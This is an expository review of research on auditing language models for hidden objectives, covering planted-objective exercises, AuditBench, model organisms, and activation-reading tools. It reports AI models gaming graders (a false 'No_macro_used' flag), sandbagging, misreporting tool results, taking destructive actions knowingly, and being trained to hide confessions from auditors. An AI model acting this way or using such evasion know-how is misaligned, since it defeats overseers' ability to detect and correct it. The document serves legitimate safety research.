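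*Alignment is localized* reports an experiment that swapped activations, one layer at a time, between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Moving the tuned model's middle-layer activations into the base model made it favour the preferred answers more. This result is compatible with the previous finding, despite the apparent conflict, because a signal can be strongest in a few layers and still involve a great many neurons. The activations swapped at one layer also reflect what earlier layers computed, so the method shows where the signal is present better than where training put it. The author calls this a limited study of one model family and one dataset.

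These experiments started from a known behaviour and looked for its mechanism, but an auditor would often not know what to look for. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tried working without that knowledge on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The others had learned to give bad advice, to play a game in which they hide a secret word, or, in one case, to favour cats after training only on number sequences.

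Minder and colleagues ran each model and its original version on the openings of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the training. At each of the first five tokens, they computed the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations and averaged it across the texts. To interpret this average difference, they inserted it into a prompt that gets a model to repeat a word, and recorded which words came out. They also added it to the model's activations while it answered everyday requests. For the model that favoured cats, the words included "cat" and "kitty", and with the difference added, its joke about a barista and a quantum physicist included a "cozy cat coffee".

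To measure how useful this was, they gave the activation results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to each model. It identified the broad training objective in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent also scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail on 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second. Another language model graded the answers, but changing the grader made little difference. This is good evidence that the activations contained information the agents couldn't easily get by prompting.

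It is much weaker evidence about preference training. All the model organisms had trained on narrow data, and the traces seem to come from overfitting to whatever the training examples had in common. When the researchers took the part of the activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's values, three models got worse at predicting their training data, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing the training data with an equal amount of ordinary text removed most of the trace, and no agent then averaged more than 2 out of 5. In two of three models, this did relatively little to weaken the false facts the models had learned, so a model can keep what it learned after the trace has largely gone.

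Minder and colleagues found few or no readable traces after broad fine-tuning of the kind used for chat models. Preference training also uses varied data, so the method could work well on the models researchers use to test it but miss what ordinary preference training taught a released model.

### Inferring a reward from outputs

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would make an observed behaviour a good choice. Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour, so *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a probability distribution over rewards instead of picking one.

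They tested this on models whose reward they knew. They trained models ranging from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B to avoid toxic text, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. For each prompt, they collected a continuation of about 20 tokens from the trained model, $o^+$, and another from the original model, $o^-$. They then estimated the reward from these pairs, without the classifier's scores. They modeled the reward as a weighted sum of text features, $R_w(o) = w \cdot \phi(o)$, and treated the trained model's text as the preferred answer in a Bradley-Terry comparison.

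The features $\phi(o)$ come from the language model's internal representations of the text, but the method uses them only to describe finished text. It doesn't examine how the model generated that text.

Each weight starts with a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. Bayes' rule then moves probability towards weights that make the observed pairs more likely. Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds and used the result of each round as the starting point for the next. They tracked the remaining ambiguity with the log-determinant of the distribution's covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution narrows.

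The inferred reward scored the trained model's text higher in 75.2% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and in 77.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers repeated the test with a reward for helpfulness, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

They then used the average of the inferred distribution as the reward to retrain the original Llama-3.2-1B. With rewards from the second round onwards, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the real classifier. With the first-round reward, the model produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words because they have almost no content. Retraining is a harder test than predicting preferences, because optimisation exploits errors in the reward that may never show up in comparisons of ordinary answers.

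Bou and colleagues also take the narrowing distribution as evidence that ambiguity has fallen. The log-determinant was −196 with single-round inference and −897 with five rounds, although accuracy on pairs stayed almost the same (76.0% and 75.2%). But the method treats the weights as independent when it approximates the distribution, so the distribution can narrow while the ambiguity remains.

In the earlier example, the correct answer is always the confident one. Let $w_1$ be the weight on correctness and $w_2$ the weight on confidence, each with a starting variance of 1. The comparisons depend only on $w_1 + w_2$, so they carry no information about $w_1 - w_2$, whose exact variance stays at 2 however much data is collected. Suppose there is enough data that either weight would have a variance of 0.01 if the other were known. The independent approximation then gives each weight a variance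 of about 0.01, and their difference about 0.02. The log-determinant falls from 0 to about −9.2, and the method reports an even blend of correctness and confidence with little uncertainty, even though other blends with the same sum fit the data equally well.

Still, the uncertainty estimates can be useful. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some outputs, the variance of the inferred reward ranked a marked output above a clean one 86–88% of the time, compared with 55–58% for the toxicity classifier, which is close to chance. An auditor could use this variance to spot unusual text on which the inferred reward is unreliable, but not to resolve an ambiguity that runs through all the normal text.

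### Searching for objectives in plain language

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, describe rewards in words. Their method, Obj-Disco, needs several saved versions of the model from different points in training, and the reward signal used to train it. The developer already knows how high each answer scored and wants to know what earned the score. Each round of the search has four steps:

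1. The method predicts rewards from the objectives it has found so far. From 100 random prompts, it picks the 25 where the predictions are worst.
2. A language model reads how the answers to those prompts changed during training and proposes objectives that might explain the change, such as "increase response length".
3. Another model scores the answers on each proposed objective. The method selects the objective that most reduces the prediction error.
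4. The method keeps that objective only if a panel of models gives similar scores from its description, and if the trained model's score on it follows a regular trend during training.

A regression then gives each objective a weight. The search is greedy, so it never revises an earlier choice. If "sound confident" and "be correct" explain the rewards equally well, then once the search has picked one, the other adds nothing to the explanation.

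Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on tasks including summarising and dialogue. They built the reward from three known objectives in some experiments and used real reward models in others. They report that Obj-Disco consistently captures over 90% of reward behaviour. To get this figure, they trained a new model on the objectives Obj-Disco discovered, then divided its average score under the true reward by that of a model trained on the true reward.

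That is a useful test of whether the objectives can stand in for the reward, but the 90% is hard to interpret without the starting model's score. It doesn't mean that the objectives explain 90% of what training changed. If the starting model scores 8, training on the true reward raises this to 10, and training on the discovered objectives raises it to 9, then the ratio is 90% but the discovered objectives produced only half the improvement. Adding 90 points to every score would raise the ratio to 99% without changing which behaviour is best.

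People's judgments were more mixed. Sixteen participants made 480 choices about which of four answers most resembled one from the original trained model. They chose the answer from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives most often, but only 35.6% of the time. A simpler method that proposed all its objectives at once got 27.1%, and the untrained model got 20.6%.

Obj-Disco found that a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness also rewarded responses that fit the objective "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts", though with a small weight of 0.08, compared with 0.27 for longer answers. It found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 trials. The method that proposed everything at once never found one, while a search restricted to 15 objectives chosen in advance found one in 44.1%. All the trials used the same reward model, so the 58.8% is how often a repeated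 search succeeds on one case, and it doesn't measure what share of different faults the method would find.

### Does the model pursue the objective?

Even a correct account of the reward does not establish what objective the trained model pursues. When removing a feature changes a reward model's score, researchers know that the feature affects what training rewards. Saying that the model pursues an objective is a larger claim, because it predicts what the model will do in untested situations.

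A language model trained against the reward model that penalizes web addresses might stop giving links, or it might have produced too few of them during training for the penalty to matter. If it stopped, it might have learned only to avoid links, or it might have learned a broader habit, such as giving answers that a rater wouldn't bother to check. When someone asks for a source in another form, a model with the narrow habit might still answer reliably, while one with the broader habit might invent a book title. Removing the link feature from the reward model can't show which habit the language model learned.

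Training a new model on an inferred reward shows that the reward is enough to produce the behaviour, but the original model may produce it in another way. For example, Yang and colleagues reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did by editing activations without changing any weights, though text quality fell somewhat. Judged by toxicity alone, the edited model and the DPO model would have seemed equivalent.

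The two approaches are more useful together. Inference from behaviour can suggest several possible objectives in plain language, and researchers can then look for inputs where those objectives predict different answers. Even small changes in wording can be informative. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* found that reward models contradicted their earlier preferences when an answer was paraphrased without changing its meaning. If no available input separates the possible objectives, researchers can alter the model's activations and see which objective best predicts the result.

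This works only if the true objective is among the candidates. Riggs had a single number to explain, had a specific hypothesis about what affected it, and could remove any feature, yet some of the difference in reward remained unexplained after a couple of hours. The unexplained part may include harmless detail that the autoencoder copied badly, but it may also include a preference that nobody thought to look for.

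## How often do auditors find an objective that was planted on purpose?

Researchers measure how often auditors miss a hidden objective by planting one in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 exercise, three of four teams succeeded. In 2026, an automated auditor was tested on a benchmark of 56 models. It found the planted behaviour in about a third of its attempts when it could only chat with the models, and in just over half with the best tools. On the hardest group of models, its success rate averaged 22%, and most of the tools slightly lowered it.

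### Planting an objective

The 2025 exercise comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, or lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in two stages.

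In the first stage, the researchers trained the model on documents that reported these errors as fact. Another language model wrote the documents as paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, and many cited a fictional Oxford study. Afterwards, the model could describe the errors but exploited them no more than before. In the second stage, the researchers trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 errors, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward that simulated a reward model making those 47 errors. The other five appeared only in the documents.

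Together, several tests are strong evidence that the model had learned a general objective, which was to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly. The model exploited the other five errors more often too, which it would have had no reason to do if it had only picked up 47 habits. It also exploited errors that had not appeared in its training. When the researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models like code blocks, and then asked about a different article, it sometimes put an unnecessary code block in its answer. It was less likely to adopt a preference when the article attributed it to some other group, such as mathematicians, so general suggestibility doesn't explain the result. The effect was much weaker when the researchers skipped the documents and ran only the second stage.

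At first the model sometimes admitted this when asked. The researchers therefore made one of the 47 errors a severe penalty for admitting that flaws in preference training might affect a model's behaviour. They also trained the model to resist prompts designed to extract a confession.

### Four teams look for it

The teams knew that something might be wrong with the model, but not what. Their final task was to explain why it ended poems with verses about the poem itself, and to list other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to trace the behaviour to errors in the reward model and name more than 90% of those errors. The model had never been rewarded for exploiting five of them, including the one behind the poem verses.

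| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Autoencoder feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Autoencoder features and behavioural attacks | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data, no autoencoders | Behavioural attacks, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
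| 4 | Inputs and outputs only | Failed | 14+ | 70+ |

All three successful teams identified the planted objective by finding the fictional documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million text sequences in their copy of the pretraining data. They could then easily learn more by reading the list of errors or asking the model about the Oxford study. Team 4 named fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

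Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through almost 200 of the features active at the end of it. One was most active on training documents about reward-model errors. Team 2 began by cataloguing odd answers and found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject. Similar features led the team to some training examples that mistakenly still contained hidden-reasoning tags. It used these tags in behavioural attacks, then wrote a prompt listing the behaviours it had found. The eighth most active feature on that prompt led to the documents about reward-model errors.

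Team 3 had access to the model's weights but used only its outputs and training data. It tried prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The team wrote openings that suggested a private note about what not to mention, and across hundreds of continuations the model sometimes mentioned reward models and the Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when a recurring fictional name in the data led it to the documents.

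The 90-minute result makes sparse autoencoders look somewhat better than they are. Marks and colleagues had planned to give only one team access to them. One member, in New York, solved the problem before most of the team in California had woken up, so the researchers split the team in two. Team 1's time is therefore the time of the fastest person on a larger team. Without the split, two teams out of three would have found the objective.

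The researchers also found that Team 1 hadn't needed the model's internals. They used Team 1's sentence as the query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity in meaning, and one of the fictional documents came 20th. The search ran on a small unrelated model, so it can't have extracted anything hidden in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The autoencoder feature may likewise have responded to the topic of misbehaving AI in Team 1's sentence.

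Autoencoders did better in a follow-up study, where they revealed evidence that a search of the training data had missed. Searching the data with an odd chocolate recipe returns more recipes, but when the model processed such a recipe, features about reward-model errors were active alongside those about cooking. Two such features were also among the 83 that were active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn, a list short enough for an auditor to read through easily. Altering features of this kind changed how likely the model was to produce the behaviours, though sometimes in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. However, the researchers already knew the answer, and they thought of checking the turn markers only after noticing a relevant feature there.

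The blind exercise itself is better evidence for the value of training data. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for a general audience, describes access to the data as crucial, since the one team without it failed. But that team, Team 4, also came from outside the company and had no access to the weights, and there were only four teams. The planted objective was also unusually easy to find in the data because the documents spelled it out, and a real audit may have no such documents.

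Learning from such documents probably also made the model easier to question. With prefilling, it mentioned reward models or preference training in 11% of answers, even though its training had included such attacks. When the researchers had it continue plain text about "the assistant" outside the chat format, 11.4% of the continuations revealed important information about the errors. Even an empty prompt produced such information 2.4% of the time, which would be unlikely if the model had never read an explicit account of its objective.

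### Testing the tools on 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some are easy to notice, such as flattering the user in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, because it starts each audit afresh, whereas a person auditing the same model again would remember the answer.

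Researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on example conversations that showed it or on synthetic documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An auditing agent tried every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

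The table shows its average success with some of the tools. It could always chat with the model as well.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In a March 2026 announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues reported a slightly higher chat-only rate, about 37%, and rates above 50% for the best tools. In text completion, the model continues text without any chat format, and in user sampling, it writes the user's next message. "Scaffolded" means a second language model writes many varied prompts and passes all the results to the agent. Without scaffolding, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

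White-box tools helped mainly on the easier models. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the agent's success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% across five white-box tools. The rate hardly changed on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

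Some gains were much larger than the averages suggest. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards specific AI legislation. On one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The March announcement reports the same comparison as 88% against 0%. Sparse autoencoders raised the count to 8 of 16 by revealing features about AI governance, which prompted the agent to ask about policy. But the agent didn't need the evidence in the activations in this case, because it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits with each of two tools that don't use the model's internals, scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion.

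No white-box tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic staff, but having the model write user messages did. Some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

These success rates measure detection under favourable conditions. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, the agent is told to look for one, and it succeeds if at least one of its ten guesses is right. The rates don't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. They can also understate what the agent finds, because Llama had some odd behaviours to begin with and the agent got no credit for finding those.

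### From a tool's output to the right conclusion

Some tools look informative but do little to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues gave a tool's output to a judge who knew the planted behaviour and asked whether the output pointed to it. It often did, but an agent with the same tool did no better than with chat. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often don't use the tools they are given, or use them badly. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they often supplied an opening the audited model would probably have written anyway. This explains much of the benefit of scaffolding, which takes those choices away from the agent.

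A tool can also distract the agent from a method that already works. With summaries from Petri, the agent found the model that defers to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 with chat alone. But it found the one that cares strongly about animal welfare in only 37, down from 60, which nearly cancels the gain. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used those questions to follow up possible problems that Petri had flagged, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering, which alters a model's activations to make it more truthful, often led models to confess to faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

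Auditing agents can have good evidence and still miss the right hypothesis. One model with a planted objective cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The agents had to think of the connection themselves, while the judge only had to recognise it. The same gap between recognising an answer and thinking of it affects the follow-up to the 2025 exercise, where researchers who knew the answer chose which features to examine. The gap also depends on the agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that it may narrow as agents improve.

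In the later paper *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained a single set of additional weights that made each copy describe its own behaviour in plain sentences. The auditor attaches these weights to a new version of the model and asks it what it has learned. On AuditBench, the agent succeeded 59% of the time with this tool, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. The lead over black-box methods is uncertain, since *AuditBench* reports a 58% success rate for scaffolded text completion, a black-box method.

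Shenoy and colleagues also tried the tool on a replica of the 2025 model. With the tool, the replica reported 16 of its 52 behaviours, up from 2, but never the objective that connected them. Auditors who had only this list could train away several unwanted behaviours without removing their cause.

The signal was weaker on two models from an exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both had learned to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter attached, they described something like sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models without the fault. A signal this weak might justify a closer look at a model, but it wouldn't be enough to conclude that the model was sandbagging.

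### How training changes the odds

How easily a planted behaviour is found can depend on how the model was trained. In AuditBench, the agent's success rate across all the tools averaged 51.3% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. On the second group, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than about two percentage points.

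Both kinds of training against confessing used conversations in which an automated attack had got the model to reveal its behaviour. A language model rewrote the answers to remove the confession. The weaker method, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), is a form of preference training that learns from unpaired examples of good and bad answers. It made the rewritten answers more likely and the original confessions less likely. Before this training, models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests and those trained on conversations in about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

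The planted behaviours survived KTO, so it made models harder to audit without making them behave better. This happened because the researchers used KTO to suppress confessions, so the result doesn't show that ordinary preference training hides anything. Scaffolded text completion still worked on models that had learned from documents, succeeding 82.6% of the time after KTO, compared with 86.6% after supervised fine-tuning.

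Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied the effect of training when no one tried to conceal the planted behaviour. They planted three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training until the models showed it about equally often. The tools should have done about equally well on each version if only the strength of the behaviour mattered.

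Activation oracles led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the quirk was planted by adding examples of it to the preference data that the model's original developers had used for direct preference optimisation. The model then learned the quirk along with everything else in that stage, which makes this the closest of these experiments to a model picking up a fault during ordinary preference training. A quirk planted this way was also especially hard to find with steering, though one of the other tools did comparatively well on the Italian food model. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the gaps.

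A procedure that needs fewer resources produced models that were equally hard to audit. Szablewski and colleagues took a model that already had a quirk and trained a second model on its answers. Activation oracles succeeded on 16.3% of tests of these second models, and on 5.6% when the first model had learned its quirk through direct preference optimisation. This may be because the second model is trained only on the first model's fairly ordinary answers, not on the unnatural text that planted the quirk.

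### Are planted faults a fair test?

These results support the objection that planted faults are too easy to find. Researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave readable traces in its activations. Mixing ordinary text into the training examples removed most of those traces in the earlier experiments, but it was unreliable in *The Model Organism Lottery*. Of eight comparisons, mixing made the planted quirk harder for activation oracles to find in two, made it easier in two, and left the difficulty about the same in four.

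Planted faults can also be too hard to find. The models in the 2025 exercise and in AuditBench were trained to keep a secret, while a model with an accidental fault may have had no such training. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that narrow training can also damage a model in ways that defeat the auditor. One set of models had learned a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car, from examples answered only "yes" or "no". When asked to explain a decision, a damaged model gave no reasons.

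Wang and colleagues then reanalysed 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more its quirk showed up in the logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into words (the correlation was 0.76). This suggests that a tool can look worse than it is when it's tested on damaged models. But the pattern wasn't consistent when they planted demographic biases in models that answer medical questions. A similar tool revealed more about a racial bias in models with better medical knowledge, but less about a gender bias in models that were better at chatting. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that damage alone causes the differences.

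The usual reply to the objection is that planted faults come with a known answer. Anthropic gives this as its reason for training a model with a hidden objective, since otherwise nobody could have graded the teams. This is a good reason to use planted faults, but it doesn't justify applying a detection rate from AuditBench to a released model. If planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, a tool that misses them will probably miss natural ones too, but a tool that finds them may still miss natural ones. If they are harder, a tool that finds them will probably find natural ones too, but a tool that misses them may still find natural ones. The evidence from 2026 suggests that some planted faults are easier to find and others harder, so a score on one kind is difficult to interpret, whether it is high or low.

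A tool that works on faults planted in many ways is safer to rely on. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing on models built by several methods, including the hard ones trained on another model's answers. Wang and colleagues recommend planting the fault with direct preference optimisation, which did less damage than supervised fine-tuning, and then moving the weights part of the way back towards the original model. On one of their medical models, moving the weights a fifth of the way back restored some of the lost quality without weakening the planted bias.

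Natural faults can sometimes serve as known answers too, if another method has already found them. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small random fraction of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it faster. This method distinguished five models with planted behaviours from clean ones when ten prompting attacks could not. They then tried it on an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, after a large prompt search had found it falsely claiming to have run code. Updating 5% of the weights brought out 64% as much of this behaviour as updating all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the search had looked for but not found.

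The auditor still has to guess the behaviour before testing for it, and Kane and colleagues didn't compare their method with others in a realistic audit. Scoring audits against natural faults also limits the test to faults that some existing method can find, so researchers have to plant faults to learn what all the methods miss.

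## What have internal checks found in released models, and did the findings change anything?

Released models have no deliberately planted faults, so researchers can't grade an audit against a known answer. They have to corroborate what they find inside the model with other evidence. During 2026, Anthropic's researchers used internal checks to explain several odd behaviours in Claude models, and one explanation led them to faulty training data. They also found signs that models had recognised a test or a grader without mentioning it. There is much less evidence that internal checks can support a claim that a model is safe. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from its models that year, citing a set of incidents.

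*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety test of Claude Opus 4.6. The test checks whether the model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is going to retire it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided not to, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But a text description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that suspicion affected the decision, the test gives less reason to expect the same restraint in ordinary use.

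### Turning activations into text

The description came from a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed version is a piece of text. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers take the activations from one layer of the model at one token.
2. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives those activations in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of them.
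3. A second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only the description and estimates the original activations.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to make its estimates more accurate. It also uses reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour descriptions that lead to accurate estimates.

If $h$ is the original list of activations, $\hat{h}$ the estimate and $\bar{h}$ the average over many texts, the quality of the reconstruction is

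$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

Fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it is always exactly right. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the reconstructions from text missed 20% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

This objective does not require the text to be readable or true. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on ordinary summaries, and added a penalty of the kind used in preference training to limit how far the verbalizer could drift. To check for a code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstruction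 got only slightly worse, which suggests that it depends on the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions identify something the model uses. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. When they added it strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd, but editing a description unrelated to the model's plan probably would not have changed the rhyme this way.

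The main danger in using an NLA is that it makes things up. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. The researchers rely on both patterns when they read the output. However, they could only check claims about the input text, not claims about what the model suspects. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it might infer something the original model never did.

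The initial summaries could also bias the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them in response to a prompt asking what a language model must be "thinking about", which the researchers acknowledge is leading. The choice of layer matters too. An NLA helped auditing agents identify the planted objective from the 2025 exercise without access to training data, but descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer didn't include the general idea of reward-model errors.

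### Reading words from the middle of a computation

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, produces a list of words instead of a paragraph. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. In this case, it records how much each number near the model's output would change if a number at an intermediate layer increased slightly. The slopes differ from one piece of text to another, so researchers average them over a large number of token positions. In simplified form, the lens is

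$$\bar{J}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_{\ell,i}, \qquad \text{word scores} = W_U\,\bar{J}_\ell\,h_\ell$$

$h_\ell$ is the model's activations at layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts its final activations into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words are those that $h_\ell$ would typically make the model more likely to output. The J-lens accounts for what the layers after $\ell$ usually do, whereas the logit lens applies $W_U$ directly to $h_\ell$, as if those layers did nothing.

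The lens picks out patterns that Anthropic's researchers call the J-space. The researchers intervened on these patterns to test what they do. Anthropic reports that once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it could still hold a normal conversation but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. This is good evidence that the patterns affect some kinds of reasoning.

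According to Anthropic, the J-space isn't involved in most of what the model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts. A bad habit that works the way grammar does might never appear there, so an auditor who finds nothing suspicious with the lens can't assume the model has no such habit.

Averaging can also mislead. Suppose a pattern raises a word's score by 2 at nine positions, and a noisy calculation at a tenth gives −18. The average is 0, so the lens misses a pattern that had a steady effect almost everywhere. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noisy positions do corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one, which mostly means discarding the clusters that give poor readings. They report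 that it reveals intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, but the team asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

People outside Anthropic have examined the method. An independent project, *JLence*, rebuilt the lens from its published description and ran it on four small open models. The slopes matched the effects of small numerical changes to within about 1–2%. This checks the calculation but can't confirm what Anthropic found in Claude, whose weights aren't public. Anthropic also invited comments from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the theory that inspired the work. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces their responses.

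### Explaining known failures

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. To find out why, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to a conversation in which the model had switched to Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In four other conversations, each with a different language, they found similar early references to the language the model later used, while references to unrelated languages stayed near zero.

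The model seemed to repeatedly treat the user's first language as something other than English. This suggested that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers looked for such examples and found them.

This is strong confirmation because the training examples exist whether or not the NLA is reliable. Retraining the model without them would be even stronger evidence, because it would show whether they caused the problem. The NLA may not have been necessary, since a search for examples whose prompt and answer are in different languages might have found them too. But the researchers learned from it what to look for, and a developer can correct faulty data.

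The next case was harder to interpret. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. It might have been deliberately misreporting the tool's result, or it might have trusted its own arithmetic.

The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive anyone. They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and later outweighed a feature for the tool's result. The graph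 supports the claim that the model had the answer before it called the tool. It provides less support for the claim about intent, which depends mainly on where the word "deception" appeared in descriptions known to contain errors.

Internal evidence can also make a failure look worse. Claude Mythos 5, a later and more capable model, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. In its system card, Anthropic says interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If so, teaching it which actions are forbidden probably wouldn't be enough, because it takes them despite already representing them as forbidden.

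### Finding what the model didn't write down

In those cases, researchers already knew something was wrong. Finding a problem nobody has noticed is harder, and the best examples concern models that track how they will be graded.

During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers read the model's activations from a training task in which it had been told not to use macros. It used one anyway, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" in its script. According to the NLA descriptions of those activations, the model was reasoning about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead it. None of this reasoning appeared in its written output. A careful reviewer could have caught the false variable by reading the script, so the activations mainly added evidence of a motive.

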